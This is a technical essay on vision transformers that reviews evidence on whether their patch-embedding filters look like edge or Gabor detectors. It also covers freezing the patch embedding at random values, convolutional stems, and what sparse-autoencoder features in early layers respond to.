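The published evidence doesn't settle whether the filters in an ordinary ViT look like edge and colour detectors. It consists almost entirely of people looking at pictures, and most of the pictures show principal components, which are patterns that a statistical method extracts from all the filters at once, rather than the filters themselves. These components usually look like waves. A layer made entirely of small edge detectors can have the same components as a layer made of patch-wide waves, so wave-like components don't establish that the network has learned Gabor filters.

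### Pictures of principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) treats each patch filter as a list of numbers. It subtracts the average filter from each one, then finds the pattern that accounts for the largest share of the differences among the filters, then the pattern that accounts for the largest share of the remaining differences, and so on. Each pattern has as many numbers as a filter, so one can also display it as a small colour image.

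The best-known example is a figure by Dosovitskiy and colleagues showing the top principal components of the patch embedding filters in ViT-L/32. This model's patch embedding reduces each patch of 32 × 32 pixels from 3,072 numbers to 1,024. The components look like waves of various widths and directions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues call them "plausible basis functions" for the fine structure within a patch, meaning patterns that could be combined in different amounts to approximate it. This modest claim doesn't mention edges or Gabors. But the researchers call the pictures "filters" in the caption and explain only in the main text that these are principal components, so a reader who skims the figure could easily mistake them for individual learned filters.

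The training method seems to affect the components. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) trained ViTs on ImageNet with either DeiT III, which uses labels, or DINOv2, which doesn't. They displayed the top 16 components for each type of filter in their models. DINOv2 appeared to produce more high-frequency patterns, and DeiT III clearer ones.

Those pictures come from modified ViTs with built-in symmetry, where each filter must respond in a prescribed way when the patch is mirrored or rotated by 90 degrees. The equations imply that a half turn either leaves a filter unchanged or reverses all its signs. An edge detector in the middle of the patch meets this condition, but a single Gabor in the top left corner doesn't, because the half turn would move it to the bottom right. These models therefore can't show whether an ordinary ViT learns small detectors in different parts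 of the patch. Nordström and colleagues say that the filters of ordinary ViTs also differ between the two recipes, but they don't show those filters. The recipes differ in much more than the use of labels, so the cause of the difference is also unclear.

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) made a closer comparison using a convolutional network, ResNet-34. They trained one copy to classify ImageNet photographs in the usual way, and another only to match the outputs of a teacher network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. The ordinary copy's first-layer filters had noisy, high-frequency patterns. The imitating copy's were smoother and included single-colour, colour-opponent and Gabor-like filters. Both copies had the same architecture and used the same photographs, so the way a network is trained can strongly affect how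 much its filters resemble edge detectors. The photographs were augmented differently for the two copies (with random crops, distortions and so on), but Kihara and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the result.

Learning from captions instead of labels seems to make less difference. *CLIPPO* (2022) compares the top 30 components of several ViTs that learned to match photographs with captions, as OpenAI's CLIP does. When the models received captions as ordinary text, the components resembled those of a ViT trained on labels. The CLIPPO model, which receives captions as images of text, had more horizontal high-frequency patterns. This is likely because each line of text in its training images is 16 pixels high, the same height as a patch in its standard version. If the lines are aligned with the grid, letters and the gaps between lines fall at the same heights in every patch, and horizontal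 stripes represent that layout well.

It is unclear whether anyone has published similar pictures for MAE (which learns by filling in hidden patches), SigLIP 2 (a newer image-and-caption model) or DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2). The weights of all three can be downloaded, so the pictures would be easy to make.

### All 384 filters of one ViT

For individual filters, the most complete survey comes from Ottlik, in *Further Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Models*, an undated slide deck that has not gone through peer review. Ottlik looked at all the patch filters of DeiT-S/16, a small ViT with 384 channels, and sorted them into five categories:

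| Category | Filters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 311 | 81% |
| Regular, but more black | 36 | 9% |
| Almost a colour | 19 | 5% |
| Solid colour | 14 | 4% |
| Very dark | 4 | 1% |

The slides compare these filters with those in InceptionV1's first layer, which Ottlik describes as mostly interpretable, with many colour contrasts and Gabors. This suggests that the ViT's filters were harder to interpret, but the categories don't show by how much, because they describe brightness and colour rather than stripes, edges or orientation. The slides don't define "regular", so that group could contain clean Gabors, mixtures of several patterns, or noise. The 81 per cent therefore can't be compared with the 44 per cent of conv2d0 neurons that are Gabor filters. Rotating the residual stream could also change all the ViT's counts without changing what the network does.

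The solid-colour filters are easier to interpret. If a filter has the same weight $a_k$ at every pixel for colour $k$, its response (without the constant and position terms) is

$$\sum_{u,v,k} a_k\,x(u,v,k) = 256\sum_k a_k\,\bar{x}_k$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the patch's average value for that colour. The filter thus measures the average colour of the patch. It can't detect colour contrast, because swapping the left and right halves of the patch leaves the response unchanged. In InceptionV1, contrast between colours appears in the first layer, and units for single colours in the second. DeiT-S/16 has at least 14 single-colour filters in its first layer, or 33 if we include the ones that are almost a colour. Colour detectors also appear after the patch embedding, since *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) identifies one in layer 2.

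Ottlik suggests that the four very dark filters may not matter because a LayerNorm follows. However, only LayerNorm's learned scale could make a weak channel stronger relative to the others. How dark a filter looks also depends on how weights map to colours. If black represents zero, a dark filter has small weights, but if grey represents zero, it has large negative ones. Kihara and colleagues stretch each filter to the full range from black to white, which makes a very weak filter look as strong as any other.

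### Other networks that start with patches

ConvMixer and MLP-Mixer also begin with a patch embedding, but instead of attention, ConvMixer combines patches with convolutions and MLP-Mixer with an MLP. Single filters are more meaningful in these networks than in a ViT, because rotating the channels would change what the later layers compute. ConvMixer applies a nonlinearity to each channel directly after the patch embedding. MLP-Mixer doesn't, but its first MLP processes each channel separately across all the patches. So in either network, one can't dismiss messy filters as clean filters mixed together by a rotation.

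Trockman and Kolter (2022) introduced ConvMixer in *Convolutions Attention MLPs Patches Are All You Need?* to investigate whether ViTs owe their success partly to patches and not just to attention. They show all the patch filters for two models, one with 14-pixel patches and one with 7-pixel patches, and describe some filters as Gabor-like, some as "colorful globs" or rough edge detectors, and some as essentially noise. They suggest that more regularisation, longer training or more data might improve the noisy filters, and they warn against reading too much into the pictures.

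The ConvMixer model with 7-pixel patches is particularly useful because its first layer closely resembles conv2d0 in InceptionV1. Both have filters of 7 × 7 × 3 weights followed by a ReLU. The main difference is that conv2d0 moves its filters 2 pixels at a time, whereas ConvMixer moves them 7, so its windows don't overlap. ConvMixer also has 768 filters instead of 64. If its filters are as Gabor-like as they look, a network can learn such filters without overlapping windows in its first layer. But ConvMixer has overlapping convolutions in every later layer, and these could influence what the first layer learns.

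The filters in *MLP-Mixer* (2021) depend heavily on patch size. With 32-pixel patches, the model learned well-structured low-frequency filters that resemble Gabors. With 16-pixel patches, most filters had high frequencies and no clear structure. Both models trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million images, and the same contrast appeared at every model size. In ConvMixer, by contrast, the 7-pixel filters looked like shrunken versions of the 14-pixel ones, and Trockman and Kolter judged both sets more structured than MLP-Mixer's.

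One possible explanation is compression. The base-size MLP-Mixer has 768 channels. With 32-pixel patches, it must reduce 3,072 numbers to 768, and keeping the smooth patterns preserves most of a typical photograph. A 16-pixel patch has only 768 numbers, so the layer can keep everything without favouring smooth patterns. However, the small version has just 512 channels, so it must compress even 16-pixel patches, and its filters apparently lack structure too. Compression could still be the explanation if it only has this effect when severe.

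The famous picture of patch filters comes from ViT-L/32, whose patch embedding has to discard two thirds of the dimensions of each patch. Most ViTs in current use have patches of 14 or 16 pixels, and their filters could look quite different.

### Why edge detectors and waves give the same components

The problem with inferring Gabor filters from wave-like components is easy to see in a tiny example. Suppose a patch is a row of four pixels, and the first and last pixels count as neighbours. One layer has four filters that each detect an edge between two neighbouring pixels. Another has three filters that are waves across the whole patch, plus one that is empty:

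$$E_{\text{edge}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\0&1&-1&0\\0&0&1&-1\\-1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad E_{\text{wave}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&-1\\1&0&-1&0\\0&1&0&-1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of $E_{\text{wave}}$ is a wave with a period of two pixels, and the next two are a cosine and a sine with a period of four. If we skip the subtraction of the average filter, the principal components are the eigenvectors of $E^\top E$, the patterns that this matrix only stretches or shrinks. For both layers,

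$$E^\top E=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0&-1\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\-1&0&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors are the three waves, with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 2, and a uniform pattern with eigenvalue 0. A figure of the top three components would therefore show the same waves for both layers, even though every filter in the first layer is a small edge detector. The two layers differ only by a rotation, and component pictures don't depend on how the residual stream is rotated. This makes them more trustworthy than pictures of single filters, but it also means they can't distinguish these two layers.

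The same thing happens in larger patches whenever the filters treat all positions alike. Each entry of $E^\top E$ multiplies the weights at two pixels, $s$ and $t$, and adds up the products over all filters. Suppose the result depends only on the distance between the pixels, so that it equals $h(s-t)$. In a row of $P$ pixels that wraps around at the ends, multiplying this matrix by a cosine gives

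$$\sum_t h(s-t)\cos\tfrac{2\pi k t}{P} = \Big(\sum_r h(r)\cos\tfrac{2\pi k r}{P}\Big)\cos\tfrac{2\pi k s}{P}$$

The bracket is a number, so the cosine and the matching sine are both eigenvectors. Real patches don't wrap around, which distorts the waves a little near the borders. A layer with copies of one Gabor filter at every position would fit this description, and PCA would turn those copies into a set of waves.

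In photographs, too, the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on how far apart they are and in which direction, and hardly at all on where they lie in the patch, because the grid of patches falls on arbitrary parts of a scene. The principal components of image patches are therefore close to waves. Low frequencies come first because they have much more power. For ImageNet, Kihara and colleagues report that power falls with frequency $f$ roughly as $1/f^{2.46}$, so doubling the frequency cuts the power by a factor of about 5.5.

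Training can transfer these image statistics to the filters even if the network learns nothing about edges. With plain gradient descent, each step changes the patch embedding by

$$\Delta E = -\eta \sum_n \delta_n x_n^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $x_n$ is a patch and $\delta_n$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its token. Each filter therefore changes by a weighted sum of patches. If the gradients were random numbers unrelated to the patches, the components of these changes would on average match those of the patches, and so would again look like waves. Adam rescales the steps, so this holds only approximately for real ViTs. Training a ViT on randomly shuffled labels would be a good control. If its components also look like waves, the waves say little about what a network needs in order to recognise objects.

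Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that a different method finds Gabor-like patterns in the same kind of data. Their method, sparse coding, describes each patch $x$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and minimises

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big\rVert^2+\beta\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\beta$, favours descriptions in which most strengths are close to zero. Applying this to 16 × 16 patches of natural scenes produced patterns that were small, oriented and limited to a narrow range of frequencies, much like the Gabor filters of the visual cortex.

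PCA and sparse coding produce different filters because PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which contain no information about how waves of different frequencies line up to form an edge. Describing a sharp edge in one corner of a patch takes many patch-wide waves, but a few Gabors in the right place can describe it well. Sparse coding favours descriptions that use few filters, so it finds the Gabors.

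A ViT's patch embedding has no sparsity penalty on its outputs and no nonlinearity, so there is less reason to expect Gabors in its individual rows than in the first-layer filters of InceptionV1 or ConvMixer. Gabors, like opposite pairs, are more likely to appear in the hidden layer of the first MLP.

Smooth components show that training has shaped the layer, because the components of a random matrix look like noise. Together with their singular values, the components also show which frequencies and colours the layer amplifies. If DINOv2 does produce more high-frequency components than DeiT III, for example, its first layer probably gives more weight to fine detail. But the components can't show whether the filters are localised, which distinguishes a Gabor from a wave. The top 16 or 30 components are also a small fraction of the several hundred in a typical ViT, and figures without singular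 values don't show how much of the layer those components account for.

### Fitting a Gabor to each filter

A better test is to fit a Gabor to every filter and measure how well it matches. With $g$ as the Gabor formula from the first section, the model for filter $c$ is

$$\hat{E}_c(u,v,k)=a_k\,g(u-u_0,\;v-v_0)+m_k$$

The centre $(u_0,v_0)$ places the Gabor within the patch, $a_k$ sets its strength in each colour, and $m_k$ is a constant for each colour. Together with the Gabor's angle, wavelength, phase and two widths, this makes 13 numbers to describe the 768 weights of a filter in ViT-B/16. A computer adjusts them to minimise the squared error, starting from many different values because the search can get stuck. The result is the share of variance explained,

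$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_{u,v,k}\big(E_c-\hat{E}_c\big)^2}{\sum_{u,v,k}\big(E_c-\bar{E}_{c,k}\big)^2}$$

where $\bar{E}_{c,k}$ is the filter's average weight for colour $k$. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit.

The same formula covers both main families of filters in conv2d0. For a black-and-white Gabor filter, the three values of $a_k$ are nearly equal. For a green-purple contrast filter, the value for green has the opposite sign from those for red and blue.

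A high $R^2$ alone isn't enough, because a patch-wide wave is also a Gabor with a very wide window. If the window has a width $\sigma$ of 4 pixels, a Gabor in the middle of a 16-pixel patch fades to 14 per cent of its strength at the patch's edge. With a $\sigma$ of 16 pixels it still has 88 per cent there, so it is practically a plain wave. The fitted widths therefore have to be part of the result:

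| Filter | Likely $R^2$ | Fitted window |
|---|---|---|
| Small edge or line detector | high | much smaller than the patch |
| Patch-wide wave | high | as wide as the patch or wider |
| Mixture of several Gabors | moderate or low | varies |
| Noise | low | varies |
| Solid colour | unreliable, since there is almost no variation to explain | meaningless |

The scores also need baselines. One is smooth random noise with the same power at each frequency as the trained filters. This is a fairer comparison than pure noise, which would be too easy to beat, because smooth blobs can resemble a Gabor by chance. Another is the layer's own principal components, which should score well on $R^2$ but have wide windows. Randomly rotated copies of the layer, as proposed earlier, are a third. The method should also recover most of the 28 Gabors already identified in conv2d0, since a method that misses those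 can't show that a ViT has none.

One could also check for pairs of filters with opposite signs, which are common in conv2d0 but unnecessary in a ViT's patch embedding. *MLP-Mixer* does this for a different layer, the MLPs that mix patches, by matching each hidden unit with the unit closest to its negative and showing the two side by side. The same procedure should find many nearly opposite pairs among the patch filters of ConvMixer, which has a nonlinearity after the patch embedding, and fewer in a ViT.

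There doesn't seem to be a well-known study that fits Gabors to a ViT's learned patch filters, although an appendix somewhere could easily contain one. *FViT* (2024) builds adjustable Gabor filters into a vision transformer to imitate biological vision, so the Gabors in it aren't evidence of whether an ordinary ViT would learn them.

Kihara and colleagues use a simpler measurement, but they applied it only to ResNet-34 and left ViTs to future work. For each first-layer filter, they measured how similar the red, green and blue weights are and how strongly weights correlate across nearby pixels. On the second measure, noise scores near zero and smooth patterns score high. The network trained only on the event-camera teacher scored well above the ordinary network on both measures, while a network trained on a mixture of labels and the teacher's outputs scored close to the ordinary one on average.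 Kihara and colleagues caution that averages over all filters need not agree with pictures of individual filters, so a few attractive examples can misrepresent the whole layer.

For a ViT, it would be better to sum the products of neighbouring weights over all filters before dividing by the total squared weight. The result then depends only on $E^\top E$, so rotating the residual stream can't change it. This would reliably measure how smooth a patch embedding is, and could be used to check the reported difference between DINOv2 and DeiT III. It couldn't distinguish small Gabors from patch-wide waves, so testing whether filters are localised would still require fitting them one by one.

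## Does the first layer need to be learned at all?

A ViT can learn good image features with its patch embedding frozen at its random initial values, and in experiments from 2021, freezing it raised accuracy. Good features therefore don't require Gabor-like patch filters. A trained patch embedding may still learn something useful, though, and if it is frozen, the missing filters could form in block 1. Other researchers made the opposite change, replacing the patch embedding with several small trained convolutions, which made ViTs easier to train.

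### Freezing the layer at random values

Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, wanted to train ViTs without labels. Their method, MoCo v3, takes two random crops of each photograph, alters their colours and sharpness, and trains the network to recognise that they belong together. If $q$ is the network's output for one crop, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_q = \log\Big(1+\sum_{k^-} e^{\,q\cdot(k^- - k^+)/\tau}\Big)$$

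Here $k^+$ is the output for the other crop of the same photograph, each $k^-$ is the output for a crop of a different photograph, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.2. A slowly updated copy of the network produces the $k$ vectors. The loss is small when $q$ matches $k^+$ much better than it matches any $k^-$. The team tested the trained network by linear probing, which keeps the network fixed and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs.

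Training was unstable, but the final accuracy still looked respectable, so the problem was easy to miss without a more stable run for comparison. ViT-B/16 reached 71.5 per cent accuracy with about 1,000 images per training step, 72.6 with 2,000, 72.2 with 4,000 and 69.7 with 6,000. At the two larger settings, accuracy dipped suddenly during training and then recovered. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network partly started again after each big dip.

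The team then tracked the size of the gradients in every layer. Each dip followed a sudden spike in the gradients, which appeared first in the patch embedding and tens of steps later in the last layers. So they kept the patch embedding matrix $E$ at its random starting values and trained the rest of the network as usual.

With the first layer frozen, the training curves became smoother and accuracy rose. For MoCo v3, accuracy rose by 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points at increasing learning rates (the size of each training step), and the best run reached 73.4 per cent. Repeating a run with identical settings often changed the result by 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the smallest gain is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Freezing also helped three other methods of training without labels. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points with SimCLR and by 1.3 with BYOL. With SwAV, where unstable runs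 failed completely, freezing allowed a higher learning rate, and accuracy rose from 65.8 to 66.4 per cent.

Chen and colleagues think the patch embedding is unlikely to be the cause of the instability. Even with the layer frozen, training became unstable if the learning rate was too high. They think the problem affects all layers, and the first is just the easiest to treat separately. They also mention that Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who introduced the ViT, had seen the same behaviour in a convolutional network trained with labels, so the instability may have little to do with patches.

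In a longer run, the ViT-B with a frozen random layer reached 76.5 per cent, and it still reached 74.9 per cent without position vectors. The version without position vectors had no learned patch filters and no direct information about which patches were neighbours. It could have inferred some neighbours from the patches' content, but it could hardly have relied on precise detectors for edges that cross patch borders.

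### Why random weights can be enough

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the layer. In ViT-B/16, the patch embedding has as many outputs as inputs, and in larger models it has more. They call such a projection "complete or overcomplete" and argue that a random one should preserve the patch's information.

The rotation argument from earlier leads to a stronger conclusion. Take a trained ViT with an invertible patch embedding $E$, and let $F$ be a random invertible matrix of the same size. Define $A = FE^{-1}$, so that $AE = F$. Now make the same replacements as in that argument, with $A$ in place of $R$ and $A^{-1}$ in place of $R^\top$. The patch embedding becomes $F$, every token $z$ becomes $Az$, and because

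$$(WA^{-1})(Az) = Wz$$

attention and the MLP receive the same inputs as before. Without LayerNorm, the network with the random first layer would compute exactly the same function as the trained one.

LayerNorm makes the match inexact, because it now divides by the length of $Az$ instead of the length of $z$. MoCo v3 also uses fixed position vectors, which training can't adjust to suit $F$. But these restrictions are modest. At width 768, freezing the layer affects how easily training finds a solution much more than which solutions exist.

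The first learned filters simply move to block 1. If we leave out LayerNorm and whatever attention adds to the token, hidden unit $j$ of the first MLP receives

$$w_j^\top F x_n = (F^\top w_j)^\top x_n$$

where $w_j$ holds the unit's learned weights. The vector $F^\top w_j$ has one number per pixel and colour, so it acts as a patch filter even though $F$ is random. ViT-B has 3,072 such hidden units in the first MLP, each followed by the nonlinearity GELU. For any Gabor filter $g$, training could set $w_j = F^{-\top}g$ and get a unit that responds to exactly that pattern.

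MoCo v3 therefore shows that a ViT doesn't need Gabors in its patch embedding, but it may still need them elsewhere. A direct test would be to compute $F^\top w_j$ for every hidden unit of a frozen-layer model and fit Gabors to the results, as proposed in the previous section for ordinary patch filters. Good fits with small windows would suggest that the first families in the InceptionV1 catalogue had formed one layer later than usual.

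Having an inverse is also less of a guarantee than it sounds. If the weights of a random $m \times m$ matrix are independent, its singular values range from nearly zero to about twice their typical size, so it almost erases a few pixel patterns. In photographs, however, most of the power is in a small number of smooth patterns. Suppose a patch is

$$x = Ua + r$$

where the $k$ columns of $U$ are the strongest patterns, $a$ holds their strengths and $r$ is the remaining fine detail. A random projection to $m$ dimensions scales the patterns in $U$ by factors between roughly $1-\sqrt{k/m}$ and $1+\sqrt{k/m}$. With $k = 48$ and $m = 768$, the factors lie between 0.75 and 1.25, so the layer preserves the smooth part of the patch well.

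### Does it still work in a narrow network?

Width 768 may be a favourable case for freezing the patch embedding. In *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) used MoCo v3 to train ViT-Tiny, whose patch embedding reduces each patch from 768 numbers to 192. They found that a learned patch embedding performed better than a frozen one and that instability was not the main problem in small networks, but they give no figures for the comparison.

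The smaller width is a plausible explanation. At width 192, $E$ maps at least 576 independent pixel patterns to zero, and no later layer can recover them. With $k = 48$ and $m = 192$, the scaling factors in the calculation above range from 0.5 to 1.5. The smooth part survives, but the fine detail $r$ shares the same 192 dimensions and interferes with it. A learned layer could keep the useful detail and discard the rest, whereas a random matrix discards patterns regardless of their usefulness.

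But the two experiments differ in batch size as well as width. Wang and colleagues used 1,024 images per training step, whereas Chen and colleagues used 4,096 in their tests of the frozen layer. Chen and colleagues scaled the learning rate in proportion to batch size, so under their rule a quarter of the batch size would also mean a quarter of the learning rate. Even the wide ViT-B trained fairly smoothly with about 1,000 images per step. Freezing may have brought no benefit in ViT-Tiny because there was little instability to remove.

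Chen and colleagues also trained a ViT-S/16 with 384 channels and a frozen first layer, which reached 72.5 per cent after 300 epochs (passes through the training images). So a random projection can work even when it discards half the dimensions. But they don't report a version with a learned first layer, and ViT-S would probably score below ViT-B for other reasons. Isolating the effect of width would require training narrow and wide models, each with a learned and a frozen first layer, at both small and large batch sizes.

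The ViT-Tiny result is also a reason not to conclude that a trained patch embedding learns nothing. In the unstable runs, freezing the layer removed whatever it would have learned but also made training steadier. If the benefit of steadier training was larger than the loss, accuracy would rise even though the layer had been learning something useful. The 0.4-point gain at the lowest learning rate suggests that the benefit of learning was small in ViT-B, at least with this method and a short training run. Training with labels or to reconstruct missing pixels could give a different result.

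One could measure what the layer contributes by freezing it at different times, for example before training, after ten epochs and after fifty. If freezing it later improves the final result in a stable setting, the layer was learning something useful between the earlier and later freezing times.

### Replacing the projection with small convolutions

Xiao and colleagues suspected that the patch embedding made ViTs hard to train. To test this, they replaced it with a convolutional stem, a more conventional design. A network's stem is the part before its main blocks. In their version of ViT-S, the stem has four 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 2 and 48, 96, 192 and 384 channels, each followed by batch normalisation and ReLU. A final 1 × 1 convolution, with no ReLU, gives the tokens their required width.

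Halving the resolution four times reduces a 224 × 224 image to the usual 14 × 14 grid, so the transformer blocks receive the same number of tokens as before. But each token now depends on a 31 × 31 pixel window instead of a separate 16 × 16 patch, and neighbouring windows overlap by 15 pixels. Each output of the second convolution already depends on a 7 × 7 pixel window, the same size as conv2d0's in InceptionV1.

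The stem uses about as much computation as one transformer block, so Xiao and colleagues removed one block to keep the comparison fair. The modified ViT-S uses 4.0 billion operations per image, compared with 3.9 billion for the original, and has slightly fewer parameters. They trained both designs on ImageNet with labels.

The two designs differed most in how much the choice of optimiser mattered. After 50 epochs, the original ViT-S had an error of 27.7 per cent with AdamW and 33.0 per cent with SGD. The convolutional version had 24.0 and 24.7 per cent, so the gap shrank from 5.3 points to 0.7. In larger models and longer runs, the original design lost up to 10 points with SGD and often failed to train.

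The convolutional design was also less sensitive to the learning rate and to weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Xiao and colleagues trained each model 64 times with random values for both. For the ViT-B-sized model with SGD, about 60 per cent of the convolutional runs came within 4 points of the best result. Most of the original design's runs failed to converge, and fewer than 20 per cent came that close. The convolutional design also trained faster. In the smallest model, stopping after 50 epochs instead of 400 lowered accuracy by 10 points with the original design and by about 6 with the convolutional one.

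Errors on ImageNet, in per cent, show that longer training narrows the gap between the designs but doesn't close it:

| Operations per image | Patch embedding, 100 epochs | Convolutional stem, 100 epochs | Patch embedding, 400 epochs | Convolutional stem, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 billion | 33.2 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 24.7 |
| about 4 billion | 23.3 | 20.9 | 19.6 | 18.6 |
| about 18 billion | 19.9 | 18.4 | 17.9 | 17.0 |
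| about 36 billion | 19.9 | 18.3 | 18.2 | 16.8 |

More data didn't remove the difference either. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images, the largest pair of models in the table had errors of 15.1 and 14.2 per cent.

At twice the size of that pair, training with the convolutional stem became unstable in a new way, with sudden jumps in error that sometimes took several epochs to disappear. Xiao and colleagues reduced the weight decay, copied the stem from a smaller trained model and froze it. This resembles the MoCo v3 remedy, except that the frozen layers had already learned their filters. The convolutional model still had the lower error, at 13.6 per cent against 14.2.

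### Overlap and nonlinearity

The convolutional stem introduces both overlapping windows and nonlinearities, and neither seems to be enough alone. Xiao and colleagues added batch normalisation and ReLU to an ordinary patch embedding, but this didn't improve stability or accuracy. The error after 100 epochs was 23.3 per cent, compared with 23.2 without them. The change does give the layer a privileged basis, like conv2d0's, so its individual filters might become easier to interpret.

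*Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* reports that early convolutions don't stabilise training without the scaled ReLUs in the stem. Convolutions are linear, so a chain of them with no nonlinearity in between is equivalent to one larger convolution (except near the image margins). Without its ReLUs, the stem described above would be a linear patch embedding with overlapping windows of 31 × 31 pixels. Overlap alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

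One possible explanation is that the convolutional stem can apply a nonlinearity to small regions before merging them into a token. For instance, it could combine opposite edge responses and still preserve the edge's rough position in the patch. An ordinary patch embedding has to mix the whole patch linearly before any nonlinearity.

Xiao and colleagues also tried four intermediate designs, each with three 3 × 3 convolutions followed by a non-overlapping patch step of 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels. After 50 epochs, the errors were 24.3, 24.3, 25.1 and 26.2 per cent, all between those of the full convolutional stem and the patch embedding. Merging pixels in large, separate squares therefore seems to increase error even after a few convolutions. However, the designs with larger steps also had fewer channels, to keep computation similar, so step size may not be the only cause.

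These experiments measured accuracy and stability, not features, so they don't establish whether the convolutional stem learned edge detectors or whether such detectors caused the improvement. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) found that a similar stem in ViT-S improved accuracy on ordinary test images, but the patch embedding seemed to help more on images unlike the training data.

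### Building Gabor filters in

*FViT* builds Gabor filters into the network. Training adjusts five numbers for each filter (wavelength, angle, phase, width and elongation) along with the network's other weights.

The Gabor filters replace self-attention in the later blocks and are not part of the patch embedding. The model starts with three ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions, so the Gabor filters detect stripes in maps of learned features rather than edges in pixels. In the small version, 24 of the 32 blocks use filters of only 3 × 3, which is too small to contain much of a wave.

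*FViT* reports 82.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for its small model, compared with 82.0 for PVTv2-B2, a transformer of similar size, and 82.1 for ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network. But the model also has a redesigned feed-forward part (the counterpart of a ViT's MLP). With an ordinary feed-forward part, its accuracy falls to 81.6 per cent, below both other models. The published ablation changes only this part, so it does not measure how much the Gabor filters contribute.

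The results show that a competitive network can use filters restricted to the Gabor formula. Without a comparison to freely learned filters of the same size, they don't establish whether the restriction helps. They also don't test Gabors as a ViT's first layer. One could do this by fixing the patch embedding to a bank of Gabors at different positions and comparing it with a frozen random layer and a learned one. A narrow model would be the best place to try this, because at width 192 the choice of filters determines which image information the network can use at all, while at width 768 later layers could largely compensate for any invertible choice.

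### What current image encoders use

Several leading image encoders, including DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, both released in 2025, still use a plain linear patch embedding despite the advantages of convolutional stems. One practical reason may be that many training methods hide some patches and train the network to predict their content or features, which is simple when each patch is embedded separately. With a convolutional stem, the windows of visible tokens would extend into hidden patches and reveal some of their pixels, unless the designers masked the image before the first convolution.

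## What do units in the first transformer blocks respond to?

Units in the first blocks of a ViT respond mostly to colour, lines and texture, according to the few studies that have labelled them layer by layer. The amount of structure found depends on the choice of unit and on whether patches or whole images are examined. The evidence for lines comes mainly from examining the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) one patch at a time. Labels computed from whole images include colours and textures, but no edges. The labels are also coarser than the families in the InceptionV1 catalogue, so a "colour" feature in a ViT could belong to any of several families.

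A "unit" in a transformer block can be a coordinate of the residual stream, a hidden unit of the MLP, or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. The MLP's hidden layer has a privileged basis, but the residual stream largely lacks one, so a single coordinate of the stream may not correspond to anything meaningful.

### 6,600 features labelled by hand

The largest survey is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Its researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of three ViT-B models: one that had learned from labels, CLIP, and DINOv2. The first two have patches of 16 pixels and DINOv2 has patches of 14. The SAEs learned from all the tokens of the ImageNet training images. For each layer, the team chose a dictionary size and a value of $k$ that kept the fraction of variance unexplained,

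$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2},$$

below 0.15. By this measure, up to 15 per cent of the activity in a layer lies outside the dictionary, and no label covers it. Deeper layers generally needed a larger dictionary or more active features per token to reach the same accuracy, so the first layers seem to be simpler to describe.

The team then described 200 features in each of 11 layers of each model, 6,600 in all, and sorted them into categories. If the 200 are a random sample, a category that makes up 30 per cent of a dictionary should usually make up within about 6 percentage points of that share in the sample. A category that makes up 1 per cent has a 13 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample, so the survey is better for describing common categories than for ruling out rare ones.

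Features are labeled by layer and number, so L0#5 is feature 5 in layer 0. The layers run from L0 to L10, but the paper doesn't define L0. Since a ViT-B has 12 blocks, L0 is probably the residual stream after block 1 and L10 the stream after block 11, with the final block left out. But L0 could also be the stream before block 1, since some widely used software numbers layers that way.

The comparison with InceptionV1 depends on whether layer 0 is before or after block 1. Before block 1, a token is a linear function of the patch's pixels plus a position vector, so a layer-0 feature would essentially be another patch filter. After block 1, the network has applied attention and an MLP. A linear filter that responds strongly to a light line on a dark background responds with the opposite sign to a dark line on a light one, so a layer-0 feature that is strongly active for both would show that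 layer 0 comes after a nonlinearity.

### Why early features need single patches

People usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. This worked badly for the early layers, where a feature is often active in only a few patches of an image, and sometimes in just one. With 16-pixel patches, each patch covers about half a per cent of the image. The top images for a vertical-line feature might show a bus, a parrot and a kitchen, with only a short vertical line in common.

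The team therefore displayed the most active patches with their source images and class labels. Early features that had looked uninterpretable were consistently interpretable at this scale.

Once attention has added information from other patches, two identical patches can have different tokens, so looking at a patch alone doesn't show whether its surroundings affected a feature's activation. This could be tested by pasting the same patch into many images and recording how much the activation varies.

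### Are SAE features clearer than neurons?

To compare SAE features with neurons, the researchers rated 640 sets of pictures per layer, drawn from a random mix of the two, without knowing which was which. A rating of "yes" (interpretable) counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Because they might have been biased, they also had 16 students with no specialist knowledge of the field do the same task for about two hours each.

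Both groups rated SAE features as clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Scores were higher in the early and late layers than in the middle, where features often represented things that are hard to describe, such as the narrow space between two objects.

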